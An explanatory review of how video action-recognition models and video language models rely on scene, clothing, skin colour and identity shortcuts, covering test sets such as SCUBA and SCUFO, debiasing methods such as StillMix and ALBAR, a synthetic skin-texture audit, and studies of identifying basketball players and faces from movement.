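Background error is higher than human accuracy in every row, though only narrowly for the larger InternVL3. The image-text models do worst, as expected, since they received only the middle frame and could not use movement. Giving InternVL3 more frames raised its human accuracy and lowered its background error. Making the model larger also raised human accuracy but hardly changed background error. Temporal information therefore seems to help more than size.

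Some backgrounds are far more misleading than others. When someone appeared in front of the background from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP predicted that label 89% of the time. Backgrounds from "playing clarinet" never led it to predict "playing clarinet", probably because people play the clarinet in many different places.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in Slow-Only, which they trained from scratch on 50 actions. Removing the background from every video cut the background error from 23.4% to 2.1%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary clips from 49.9% to 23.5%. They got better results by keeping the full video and adding the person's outline, which the network used to adjust how much weight it gave the person relative to the background. This lowered the background error to 19.6% and raised ordinary accuracy to 52.0%. The improvement was modest, since the network still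 predicted the background's action more often than the person's (12.8%).

Adding training clips of people pasted onto unrelated photographs had a larger effect. Slow-Only's background error fell to 14.4%, though its ordinary accuracy also dropped by about three points. Some of the improvement in background error might come from familiarity with pasted figures, but accuracy on the unedited Mimetics clips also rose, from 6.9% to 10.2%.

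Changing the prompt can shift a language model's answers without retraining. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini "What is the action being performed?", its background error was 51.4%. Telling it to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings reduced this to 47.0%. They also had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, using the scores of each to revise the next. The best prompt lowered the error by 9.85 points to 41.6% and gave a human accuracy of 46.7%, so the model now chose the person's action more often than the one the background suggested.

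The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict. With one of the 20 prompts, an instruction to rely only on the person's physical actions and use no background information, the model's background error was 50.3%, hardly better than with the neutral question. I would be cautious about treating a good prompt as a fix, because a near-paraphrase can lose most of the benefit.

### What newer tests have found

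Several groups have since tested video language models on unedited clips. For *MASH-VLM* (March 2025), Bae, Kim and colleagues collected 719 YouTube clips of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 clips of empty scenes, such as a ski slope with no skier. A model scored on a clip only if it answered "yes" to a correct description and "no" to a plausible but wrong one, so random guessing would give 25%. An existing model, VideoChat2, scored 42.0% on actions in unusual places and 30.8% on empty scenes. The researchers' own model, which keeps spatial and temporal information apart, did better than VideoChat2 on empty scenes (54.9%) but worse on actions in unusual places (38.4%), so the gain on empty scenes evidently didn't carry over.

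*Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, June 2026) tests models on clips of ordinary scenes in which the usual action doesn't happen, such as a person near a piano who isn't playing it, or basketball players who dribble but never dunk. The models chose from eleven options, and the correct one was "None". The best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, was right 51.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 21.5%, although most models exceeded 90% when the action was present. People scored 86.6%, but they had the easier task of judging whether one named action was absent.

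A bias against answering "None" could explain some of these errors but not all, because accuracy rose sharply when Abdullah and colleagues replaced the action suggested by the scene with a random one. It was often nearly as high as on clips where the action occurs.

In *MoHallBench* (July 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues asked ten open models about actions that were typical of a scene but absent from the clip, and measured how errors increased as the action became more common in that kind of scene. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL, fell from 66.2% to 48.6%. Each question came in a positive and a negative form, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

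Among the actions most common in a scene, Qwen3-VL did better on those specific to that scene (66.6%) than on those common everywhere, such as picking something up (41.7%). Some of its errors may therefore come mainly from a general expectation about what people do rather than from the scene.

The strongest models may behave differently. *VideoNet* (May 2026) compared accuracy on a single middle frame with accuracy on the full video. Existing open models gained only slightly from the video, while GPT-5.4 gained significantly. That suggests GPT-5.4 makes more use of change over time, but the scene and action didn't conflict in this comparison, so it doesn't show which one the model would follow if they did.

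More detailed training captions do not necessarily help. Zhu, Huang and Zhao reported in *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (November 2026) that models fine-tuned on such captions can describe the setting correctly but invent the action. Part of their remedy is to insert each action clip at a random point in unrelated background footage, so that the model has to find the part the caption describes. But the clip keeps its own scene, so a model that finds it can still guess the action from the scene.

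### Is it wrong to use the scene?

Chung and colleagues describe a model that succeeds on backgrounds alone as "right for the wrong reason". One can object that the scene is a good reason, since people also expect to see swimming at a pool, and Zhou and colleagues' classifier lost more than half its accuracy without the background. Weinzaepfel and Rogez accept that context helps predict actions, and argue only that it is not enough for understanding them.

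Probability theory supports the objection. Let *a* be the action, *m* the movement and *s* the scene. If movement and scene are independent once the action is known, then

P(a | m, s) ∝ P(a) · P(m | a) · P(s | a)

Suppose a blurry movement is three times as likely to appear in a video of bowling as in one of shooting a goal, but a football pitch is a hundred times as likely to appear in a video of shooting a goal. If the two actions are equally common, the odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of shooting a goal. That answer would nearly always be right on ordinary footage but wrong for the football players who mimed bowling. A model can therefore have a high background error either because it ignores movement or because it sensibly gives weak evidence from movement less weight than the scene.

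The human scores from Cho and colleagues limit this defence. People saw the same misleading backgrounds and still scored about 99%, so the movements were clear enough to recognise despite the scene. But with scores that close to 100%, a matching background could hardly have raised them, so they don't show how much people rely on context when a movement is hard to make out.

The better reply to the objection is that the harm in relying on a cue depends on where the model will be used. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, define a bias cue as one that correlates with the label but can change while the label stays the same. For example, a swamp is a bias cue for frogs, because a frog in a desert is still a frog. The pool is likewise a bias cue for swimming strokes, though the water arguably isn't. As with the red jacket, relying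 on such a cue does harm only where its correlation with the label changes.

Scene and action mostly match in sports footage, so a model sorting it for a broadcaster would make avoidable mistakes if it didn't use background cues such as a swimming pool. A safety camera at a pool records the same background all day, so the background can't help a model distinguish diving from drowning.

The pairing between scene and action is also weaker in continuous footage. Footage of a basketball court usually shows no dunk, even though most dunks happen there. In the home videos that Chen and colleagues used, even the actions they classed as most typical of a scene made up at most 6.25% of the actions recorded there. This doesn't show up in datasets of short clips, because every clip contains one of the listed actions.

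Zhou and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often the pairing must fail before ignoring the background pays off. Let *c* be the share of clips in which scene and action conflict. The ordinary Slow-Only classifier scores 49.9% on normal clips and 9.6% on swaps, while the version that sees only the person scores 23.5% and 23.3%. Their overall accuracies are equal when

49.9 − 40.3c = 23.5 − 0.2c

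which gives *c* ≈ 0.66. If every error is equally costly, removing the background pays off only when about two thirds of the clips conflict. The version that reweights person and background beats the ordinary classifier at any value of *c*, because it is more accurate on both kinds of clip.

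## Do clothing and skin colour mislead models once the background is controlled?

The actor's appearance still misleads models when researchers control the background, and training a model to ignore backgrounds can make this worse. The evidence is good for appearance as a whole, which includes clothing, held objects and posture, but weak for skin colour alone and weaker for clothing alone.

Suppose a developer cuts golfers out of training clips and pastes them onto random backgrounds. The golf course no longer predicts "golf", but the cap, glove and polo shirt still do. Without the easiest cue, a model will tend to learn the next easiest, and a polo shirt is easier to learn than a swing because it is visible in a single frame. Cutting more carefully around the golfer doesn't help, because the clothes and the movement occupy the same pixels.

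### Replacing the background and freezing the actor

To measure how much the actor's appearance gives away, *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* introduced two test sets: SCUBA, which replaces the background, and SCUFO, which also freezes the actor. The researchers made them in three steps:

1. They took test clips with a mask that marks the actor's pixels in every frame.
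2. They kept those pixels and filled the rest of every frame with one still image, which was a photograph of a place, a computer-generated picture or a pattern of wavy stripes. The result is a SCUBA clip.
3. They picked one frame of the SCUBA clip at random and repeated it for the length of the clip. The result is a SCUFO clip, in which nothing moves.

If *x_t* is frame *t* of the original clip, *m_t* is a mask with 1 for the actor's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and *b* is the new background, each SCUBA frame is

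x̂_t = m_t · x_t + (1 − m_t) · b

A high SCUBA score means a model can name the action without the original background. It might be using movement, but it could also be using the actor's clothes and posture, which are still visible. A high SCUFO score means a model can name the action from how the actor looks in one frame. Relying on appearance is sometimes legitimate, since a person hanging from a bar is probably doing a pull-up.

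The researchers also combined the two scores into contrasted accuracy, the share of clips that a model labels correctly when the actor moves and incorrectly when the same actor is frozen.

One version of the tests uses clips from HMDB51, a dataset with 51 actions. Only 256 of its test clips, covering 21 actions, had masks, and each of these clips received ten backgrounds of each kind. The HMDB51 masks cover people, while the Kinetics masks also cover prominent objects. The HMDB51 results are therefore more informative about clothing, build and posture.

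Paid online workers checked whether the actions were still recognisable, with three workers watching each clip. At least two of the three could see the labelled action in 86% of the HMDB51 clips with new backgrounds. The workers had an easier task than the models because they only had to confirm one named action.

### Adding a person who does not move

A third test puts movement and appearance in conflict. The researchers cut a person out of one frame of a clip with a different label and placed that still figure beside the actor throughout a SCUBA clip with a striped background. In one example, someone swings a golf club next to a frozen tennis player. The correct label is the moving person's action.

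The table gives the accuracy of Swin-T, a small video transformer pretrained on Kinetics, after three kinds of training on HMDB51. FAME and StillMix are methods for reducing static bias.

| Training | Ordinary clips | Striped background | Stripes and a frozen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 49.7% | 47.4% |

With standard training, replacing the background lowered accuracy by about 32 points, and adding the frozen person lowered it by another 5. The first figure is approximate because the ordinary score covers the whole test set, while the other two scores cover only the clips with masks. Stripes also look unlike anything in the training data, which could lower accuracy by itself.

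The 5-point drop could come from clutter as well as from the second person's appearance. To separate the two, *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* also restricted the model to two labels, the moving person's action and the frozen person's. The standard model chose the moving person's action in 85.0% of clips and the frozen person's in the other 15%. When it could choose any of the 51 labels, it was wrong in 63% of clips. If the two-way choice simply compares the scores of the two labels, the model must have chosen a third action in at least 48% of all clips. So the frozen person does mislead the model, but accounts for a minority of its mistakes.

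The effect was larger on Kinetics, where the standard model chose the frozen person's action 27% of the time.

### How FAME strengthens reliance on the actor

FAME finds the moving regions of a training clip and pastes them onto backgrounds from other videos, much as in the golfer example. It raised SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 from 43.9% to 51.4%, averaged over the three kinds of background. Accuracy on the frozen clips also rose, from 20.5% to 26.9%, so the SCUBA gain alone doesn't show that FAME succeeded.

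Contrasted accuracy is the share of SCUBA clips that a model labels correctly when the actor moves but not when the clip is frozen. FAME raised this share by only 1.8 points, from 27.8% to 29.7%, while it raised overall accuracy on SCUBA by 7.5 points. The other 5.7 points came from clips that the model could also label correctly without any movement.

The model might still have used movement as well as appearance in those clips. But FAME also lowered the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 81.6% when the model had to choose between the moving and the frozen person. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that actor-appearance bias increased.

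Swin-T's accuracy on frozen clips also rose with FAME on Kinetics, from 18.2% to 21.3%, but the accuracy of a different network, TSM, fell slightly on frozen clips when it was trained on UCF101. Pasting people onto new backgrounds can strengthen a model's reliance on appearance, so developers would need to test for it each time.

### StillMix: making still frames unreliable

StillMix avoids the problem of separating clothes from movement by making whole frames misleading. It works as follows:

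1. Train a reference network to name the action from a single frame. This network can only learn static cues.
2. Collect the frames on which the reference network is most confident. These are the frames that give away the most, such as a golfer in full golfing dress on a course.
3. During training of the video model, blend one of these frames into some of the clips, as a transparent overlay that stays the same from start to finish.
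4. Keep the clip's original label.

For a clip *x*, a selected frame *z* and a mixing weight λ, the blended clip is

x̃ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · z, with the label of x

In the main experiments with TSM, λ was always close to 0.5, so the overlay was about as visible as the clip. A running clip might contain a semi-transparent still image of a golfer and keep the label "running". The golfer's clothes and the golf course therefore no longer reliably predict "golf". The movement still predicts the label because the overlay doesn't move.

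When the researchers gave the blended clip a mixture of both labels, in proportion to λ, instead of keeping the label unchanged, TSM's contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 fell from 42.1% to 19.4%. A mixed label trains the model to treat the still golfer as partial evidence of golf, which is the link StillMix is meant to break.

Most of the benefit comes from the blending, and less from choosing the most revealing frames. With a version of TSM pretrained only on photographs, contrasted accuracy was 6.5% after standard training, 31.2% with randomly chosen overlays and 33.1% with overlays chosen by the reference network.

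With Swin-T on HMDB51, StillMix lowered accuracy on the frozen clips from 20.5% to 13.4% and raised contrasted accuracy to 40.3%. It also scored highest in the two-way choice, at 92.5%. This last result may slightly overstate its benefit, because a frozen person beside a moving one resembles the overlays used in training.

With StillMix, ordinary accuracy rose by about a point on HMDB51 and fell by 0.2 points or less on UCF101 and Kinetics. Training the reference network takes about 8% as long as training the video model.

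StillMix helped a stronger network much less. UniFormerV2, which starts from CLIP, classified 82.9% of ordinary HMDB51 clips correctly, but also 50.8% of the frozen ones. StillMix reduced the second figure only to 49.8%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset cannot undo a preference for static cues that comes from extensive pretraining on images.

### ALBAR: penalising answers when nothing moves

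Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, attack the same problem through the training objective. The network processes every training clip twice, once as filmed and once as a motionless clip made by repeating its middle frame. Let *p* be the probabilities that the network gives to the actions in the moving clip, *p̄* those for the motionless clip *x̄*, *y* the correct action and *F* the network. The quantity to minimise is

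L = −log p_y + ω₁ log p̄_y + ω₂ Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c + ω₃ ‖∇_x̄ F(x̄)‖₂

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ set the importance of the last three terms. The four terms do the following:

- The first is the usual training penalty, applied to the moving clip.
- The second, the adversarial loss, penalises the network for giving the correct action a high probability in the motionless clip.
- The third, the entropy loss, is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all actions in the motionless clip. With 51 actions it ranges from 0 for a completely confident answer to −log 51, or about −3.9, for an even spread.
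- The fourth, the gradient penalty, discourages the output from changing sharply when the motionless clip changes slightly. Its main purpose is to keep training stable.

The entropy loss is necessary because a network can satisfy the adversarial loss by recognising the action from the still frame and then confidently giving a different answer. When Fioresi and colleagues used the adversarial loss without the other two losses, accuracy on frozen HMDB51 clips was 0%, below the 2% expected from guessing, while accuracy on SCUBA was slightly worse than with standard training. A very low score on frozen clips therefore doesn't show that a network has stopped recognising what they contain.

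The next table compares all four ways of training Swin-T on HMDB51. The last two columns add up to the SCUBA score.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Right only when the actor moves | Right moving and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 16.1% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 40.3% | 11.5% |
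| ALBAR | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 53.2% | 0.3% |

ALBAR's contrasted accuracy is 13 points higher than StillMix's, but this overstates its advantage. Its SCUBA score is less than 2 points higher, and in the conflict test, which adds a frozen second person, ALBAR scores 48.1%, StillMix 47.4% and the standard model 36.6%. Nearly all of the 13-point difference comes from predictions on motionless clips. A network could achieve this by learning to make low-confidence predictions when nothing moves while still using clothes in moving clips, and clips of real actions always contain movement. ALBAR is clearly better than standard training in the conflict test, but its advantage over StillMix is much less certain.

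Ordinary accuracy fell by about one point on HMDB51 and half a point each on UCF101 and Kinetics. Combining StillMix and ALBAR brought HMDB51 accuracy back up to 74.3%. However, accuracy is sensitive to the balance between the terms. In a version that repeated a random frame instead of the middle one, raising the adversarial weight from 1 to 4 reduced ordinary accuracy from 73.2% to 51.5%.

Fioresi and colleagues also found a flaw in the UCF101 version of SCUBA. Its masks were rectangles around the actor, so a skier on a new background still had a patch of snow around them, and a model could score well by using the background that the test was meant to remove. When they replaced the rectangles with close outlines, a standard Swin-T's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 18.8%. StillMix led ALBAR by about 10 points with the rectangles but trailed it by 1.6 points with the outlines. The results of a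 test of the actor's appearance therefore depend on how closely its masks follow the actor.

There is less evidence from unedited footage. *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition* (2022) introduced ARAS, a set of 1,038 real clips of Kinetics actions in unusual scenes. StillMix and ALBAR each raised Swin-T's accuracy on it by a little over two points. But ARAS varies the scene, so it can't show whether a model has stopped relying on clothes.

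Fioresi and colleagues also acknowledge that ALBAR assumes static information is never useful, which is wrong for an action like playing the piano. They acknowledge, too, that they did not test whether ALBAR reduces bias related to skin colour or other demographic traits, even though they give such bias as a reason for the work.

### Why change only one attribute?

In real footage, clips of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people usually also differ in things like actions, clothes, places, cameras and lighting, so a gap in a model's accuracy between the two groups may not be due to skin colour.

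Take a model that makes no use of skin colour and is right in 90% of indoor clips and 60% of outdoor clips. Suppose 80% of the clips of lighter-skinned people are indoors, but only 20% of the clips of darker-skinned people are. The model's accuracy is then

- lighter-skinned people: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%
- darker-skinned people: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Skin colour caused none of the 18-point gap. With different numbers, the differences in scene could also hide a real effect of skin colour. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded, such as whether a scene is indoors or outdoors.

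Now suppose they can show the model the same clip twice and change nothing except the actor's skin. Write the model's answer as *f*(*m*, *c*, *b*, *s*), where *m* is the movement, *c* the clothing, *b* the background and *s* the skin colour. The comparison is between

f(m, c, b, s₁) and f(m, c, b, s₂)

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer for the same input, so if its answers differ when only the skin has changed, that change must be the cause.

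Comparing real groups is still useful because it shows who gets worse service. If a camera system works badly outdoors and the people outdoors are mostly darker-skinned, darker-skinned people get worse service whatever the cause. But to fix the problem, a developer needs to know whether to work on outdoor scenes or on the model's response to skin colour.

Real people can't supply matched clips of this kind, but a simulator can. Even the same person doesn't repeat a movement exactly, as Băltărețu (2025) points out in *Are we SMPLy biased?*, and editing someone's skin or clothes in existing footage risks leaving visible traces.

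### The same movement in seven skin colours

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, an audit from April 2026, applies this method with BEDLAM, a simulator that animates clothed 3D people using motion-capture recordings. The researchers used ten movements for each of 20 actions. They rendered every movement with seven skin textures, which the supplier had sorted into categories such as African, Hispanic, Indian and white. They rendered each combination at two camera distances and against three backgrounds, for a total of 8,400 clips.

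Camera and background greatly affected accuracy, so the skin-colour test used only clips with the combination that gave the best accuracy for each action. This design leaves 200 movements in seven versions each.

They tested models trained on Kinetics without any further training. Two of the five were close to guessing and dropped out, leaving SlowFast, a video transformer called MViT, and TC-CLIP, which adapts CLIP to video. For each pair of skin textures, the researchers calculated a divergence rate:

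D(s₁, s₂) = (number of movements for which the label differs between s₁ and s₂) / N

*N* is the number of movements, and a model that ignores skin colour would score zero. All three models changed some labels. In one example, the same cartwheel was labelled "cartwheeling" when the figure had lighter skin and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin. In another, the label changed from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball". The audit shows the divergence rates in a bar chart without stating the values, but TC-CLIP had the highest rate for every pair of textures.

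The researchers then tested whether some pairs caused more changes than others. Seven textures form 21 pairs. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about one pair in 21 would appear significant by chance even if all pairs were alike. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying every *p*-value by the number of comparisons, so with 21 comparisons a pair needs an uncorrected value below about 0.0024. Several pairs were significant before the correction and almost none afterwards. (The audit does not name the test that produced the *p*-values.)

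Skin colour could still affect the labels despite this result. The test compares pairs with one another, so it would find no difference if every change of skin altered the labels equally often. The cartwheel example shows that skin texture can change a model's answer, but it is still unclear how often that happens and whether it follows a pattern that harms a particular group.

### What the audit can't settle

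The divergence rate does not show whether a model is less accurate for one skin texture than another. Suppose the model's labels differ between two skin textures in 10 of 100 pairs of clips, a divergence rate of 10%. If the model is correct only for the lighter figure in five of those pairs and only for the darker figure in the other five, it is equally accurate for both. If it is correct only for the lighter figure in all ten, its accuracy is ten percentage points higher for that figure. Counting how often the model is correct for only one figure, and which one, would distinguish these cases, and the audit's paired clips are well suited to this.

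A second difficulty is that the models usually failed to recognise the synthetic actions. Băltărețu reports that even with the best camera and background, accuracy was 38% for TC-CLIP, 12% for MViT and 10% for SlowFast. These figures are well above chance, but a model with low confidence in its answer may switch to another after almost any change to the picture.

Low accuracy also makes models harder to compare, because a model can have a low divergence rate by giving the same wrong answer every time. If SlowFast labelled every clip in the autumn park "golf", its divergence there would be zero. This complicates the audit's suggestion, based on TC-CLIP's high divergence, that greater accuracy may reduce fairness.

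The study lacks a baseline for how often labels change when one skin texture is swapped for another in the same category. The texture library could have provided one, since it contains between 3 and 12 textures per category, and the researchers picked one at random for each rendering. Comparing two textures from the same category would show how much of the divergence is general instability. Without that comparison, the rates show sensitivity to skin texture, but not how much of it is due to the difference in colour between categories.

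Even a reliable effect of skin colour could have more than one explanation. The model might associate dark skin with capoeira because of the people in its training clips. Or dark skin might stand out less against a dark background, making the limbs harder to follow. The first problem calls for different training data, and the second perhaps for better lighting or cameras. Rendering the same figures against lighter and darker backgrounds would help distinguish them.

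Using synthetic people also limits the conclusions. Each clip shows one figure filmed by a fixed camera, and the researchers suggest that the rendering may not be realistic enough to reveal patterns that exist with real people. *BEDLAM2.0* (Tesch, Becherini and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the simulator in which the cameras also move.

No one has tested clothing in this way. Băltărețu planned to, partly out of concern that a model might label someone as robbing because they wear a hoodie, but dropped the test because matching the simulator's clothes to those in the training videos proved too complex. SCUFO's frozen clips are the closest substitute, but they can't separate the effect of clothing from that of posture.

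## Can action models tell who is acting, and do they use it?

Video of people performing actions usually contains enough information to identify them, and networks trained to do so are very accurate. The evidence that action models use this information is weaker and more mixed. Models seem most likely to use identity as a shortcut when a dataset has few people and many examples of each.

### Thirteen pairs of actors

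The SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset contains videos of two people performing one of eight interactions, such as pushing. Seven people took part, in 13 pairs, and every pair performed all eight interactions. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) wanted a camera system to recognise the interaction without revealing who was involved. To measure how much the videos reveal about identity, they trained an image network called MobileNet to identify the pair from individual frames, and averaged its predictions over each clip.

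MobileNet identified the actor with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 7.7% for guessing. It still reached 90.3% when the researchers shrank the frames by a factor of 28, and 60.9% at a factor of 56. Cropping out the faces made almost no difference, because clothes and body shape also identify people. The dataset made the task easy because the actors wore very different clothes and stood in clear view in a controlled indoor setting.

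In a follow-up, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, measured how well networks could name the interaction and the pair from the same altered frames:

| Frames | Interaction | Actor pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Shrunk by a factor of 16 | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| Black boxes over faces | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| Bodies blacked out along their outlines | 44.6% | 49.5% |
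| Black boxes over bodies | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Learned filter | 82.2% | 47.7% |

The high scores in the last column show that a network can identify the pair from the video, but not that the interaction classifier uses this information, because the two columns come from separate networks. One was trained to identify the pair, and the other, a 3D convolutional network called C3D, was trained to identify the interaction.

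Knowing the pair also doesn't help by itself to identify the interaction, because every pair performs all eight. C3D could still have memorised how each pair looks when pushing, but neither column shows whether it did.

The learned filter, a small network that alters each frame, comes closer to testing this. Wu and colleagues trained it to keep the interaction recognisable while making the pair hard to identify. They then trained ten new networks to name the pair from the filtered frames, and the best was 47.7% accurate. C3D, trained together with the filter, lost only 6.6 points of accuracy in recognising the interactions. A model can therefore recognise these interactions well with much less information about identity, although the original C3D may still have used that information.

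The loss of 6.6 points is hard to interpret because the filter may also have removed details of the movement. In addition, a network can't identify a pair it has never seen, so the same pairs have to appear in training and test. C3D may therefore have lost memorised combinations that had helped it.

Testing with new networks matters because a filter can learn to fool the recognisers it trains against but may still fail against others. The best new network reached 47.7% when the researchers regularly restarted those recognisers from random weights, and 67.2% when they did not. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 papers on hiding personal information from action models and found that fewer than 10% tested attackers that adapt to the protection. The reviewed methods that train against a recogniser, as this filter does, typically lost 10–20%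 of action accuracy.

### Naming basketball players from their free throws

Models could tell the SBU actors apart by their clothes, without using movement. Lei and colleagues designed BALLER120, their collection of free throws, to test whether networks use a person's way of moving when clothes are also visible. It contains 4,583 clips of 120 players, about 38 per player, averaging 1.7 seconds each. All the players perform the same action at a professional standard, so neither the action nor obvious differences in skill reveal who they are.

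Each clip comes in three forms:

- Full appearance shows the player, including face and jersey, without the background.
- The silhouette version shows only the player's filled-in outline.
- The skeleton version shows only joint positions.

The researchers also cropped and resized the clips to a common scale, so that a player's height gives little away.

They took three networks pretrained to recognise actions in Kinetics, replaced the output layer with one that identifies the 120 players, and retrained the whole network. In one experiment they split each player's clips into training and test sets at random. In another they split them by jersey, so that every test clip showed the player in a jersey he had not worn in the training clips. Random guessing would identify the right player 0.8% of the time.

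| Network | Input | Random split | New jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | Full appearance | 98.6% | 5.3% |
| MViTv2 | Silhouette | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| MViTv2 | Skeleton | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VideoMAE V2 | Full appearance | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| VideoMAE V2 | Silhouette | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| UniFormerV2 | Full appearance | 97.5% | 22.9% |
| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.7% | 88.8% |

The difference almost disappears on the random split. When players wear a new jersey, the full-appearance networks lose between 75 and 97 points, although their input shows the movement at least as clearly as the silhouettes do. They evidently relied on the jersey. They can't have relied mainly on faces, because a player's face stays the same when he changes jersey.

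The new-jersey split is somewhat harder for other reasons too. The silhouette networks lost 7 to 11 points even though silhouettes don't show a jersey's colour or number. Perhaps the clips in the two parts came from different games or had different camera angles. But this added difficulty can explain only a small part of the full-appearance networks' losses.

Lei and colleagues also used the networks' features to search for the most similar clip among other test clips. For 85–90% of the full-appearance clips, the best match showed the right player. This does not necessarily contradict the collapse, because both clips came from the test set and the player could be wearing the same new jersey in both. The search could succeed by matching jerseys, so it is weak evidence that the features capture anything more lasting about the player.

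### How much of a player's style is movement?

Silhouettes hide faces and clothes but still reveal body shape and posture. Lei and colleagues count a characteristic pose as part of a player's "motion signature", although a pose is a static cue.

Their tests with still images help separate static cues from movement. An image network given only the first silhouette of each clip named the right player 77.2% of the time. It reached 90.4% when it received silhouettes from the whole throw but treated each as a separate picture. The video networks scored between 95.5% and 98.4%. Body shape and a series of poses therefore provide most of the information that identifies a player in these clips, and the change from frame to frame adds perhaps 5 to 8 percentage points.

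Movement appeared to matter much more in another test, where the researchers trained and tested the models on silhouettes in shuffled order. VideoMAE V2's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 43.8%, but UniFormerV2's fell only to 80.8%. The image network reached 90.4% without using the order at all, so the individual frames still contained enough information to identify most players. VideoMAE V2 probably performs poorly on shuffled input, so its 52-point drop overstates how much frame order helps identify a player.

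Blurring the outlines lowered the silhouette networks' scores by 1 to 3.4 points. This rules out a strong dependence on fine contours, such as the edge of a hairstyle, but the networks could still be using broad body proportions, which blurring preserves. Skeletons remove more of the body's shape, yet MViTv2 still identified 94.0% of players from them when the players wore a new jersey. Results from skeletons varied by network, though. On the random split, UniFormerV2 reached 87.9% and VideoMAE V2 only 25.1%.

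### What the saliency maps can show

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's score for its answer. Lei and colleagues computed such maps from the networks' internal features. For one player, Al Horford, the full-appearance network's maps highlighted the jersey and face throughout the throw. The silhouette network's maps highlighted the back and legs at first, then the thighs and arms as he rose, and finally the arms at the release. This pattern stayed similar across camera angles and differed from the pattern for another player, Ja Morant.

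These maps fit the jersey results and suggest where to look for a player's habits, but they are weaker evidence of what kind of cue the network uses. If a map highlights the elbow, the network might be using the way the elbow moves, its angle in one frame or the outline of the arm. The map also doesn't show how the network's answer would change if the elbow moved or looked different. The jersey split does test the effect of changing a cue, so it is better evidence of reliance on appearance. Lei and colleagues treat the maps as supporting evidence, not proof.

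All the BALLER120 networks discussed so far started as action models but were retrained to name the player, so their behaviour doesn't establish what an action model uses to recognise actions.

### Three-pointers against free throws

To test action recognition, Lei and colleagues collected three-point shots by 109 players and trained a full-appearance network to distinguish them from free throws. The saliency maps now highlighted the rising arms and torso and the release of the ball, even though faces and jerseys were still visible.

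The same kind of network concentrated on jerseys when its task was to name the player and on the shooting movement when its task was to name the shot. This is evidence against the claim that action models always learn the person. Appearance was equally available in both tasks, so availability alone can't explain the difference. The two tasks differed in which cue predicted the label.

The control is limited because Lei and colleagues give only saliency maps, with no accuracy figures and no test on new jerseys. The highlighted arms and torso could also mean the network used the player's pose rather than his movement. More importantly, players who take both kinds of shot are a poor guide to which one a clip shows, so learning to recognize them would have done little to improve the network's predictions. A harder test would train the network on free throws from some players and three-pointers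 from others, then swap the players' shots at test time. If accuracy collapsed, the network would have learned to recognize the players, like the model that learned to recognize the man in the red jacket.

### A few faces, thousands of frames each

Identity does seem to interfere with recognising facial movements. In *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, Ning, Onal Ertugrul and Salah (2024) trained a network to detect action units, which are small muscle movements such as raising the brows. The network works on single images, so it has to recognise the position a movement produces.

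The datasets for this task contain many images of few people. BP4D, for example, has about 140,000 labelled frames of 41 people, roughly 3,400 per person. A network can reduce its training error by learning how each of these people looks with raised brows, without learning what raised brows have in common across faces.

Ning and colleagues first used a probe to check whether a trained network's features contained identity. They trained the probe on 70 images of each person and tested it on 30. It identified the right person 83% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing. The probe was already right more than half the time after the network's first pass through the training data.

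To test whether identity also harms the network's answers, the researchers tried to remove it during training and measured accuracy on new people.

### How identity adversarial training works

Identity adversarial training adds a second output to the network and uses that output's success as a penalty. It works as follows:

1. The main part of the network, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of features.
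2. One output layer, the movement head, predicts the action units from these features. A second, the identity head, predicts which person the image shows.
3. Each head adjusts its own weights to reduce its own error, so the identity head keeps getting better at finding any trace of identity.
4. The movement head's gradient passes back into the backbone as usual and makes the features more useful for detecting movements.
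5. The identity head's gradient is multiplied by −λ on its way into the backbone. This gradient reversal changes the features in the direction that makes the person harder to identify.

If L_m is the error on movements and L_id the error on identity, the two parts of the network minimise different quantities:

backbone and movement head: L_m − λ · L_id

identity head: L_id

The weight λ sets how much accuracy on movements can be lost to hide identity. Suppose that strengthening a feature would lower the movement error by 0.3 and the identity error by 0.2. With λ = 1, the backbone's total falls by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so training strengthens the feature. With λ = 2, the total rises by 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so training weakens it. A large λ can therefore remove features that help detect movements along with the harmful ones.

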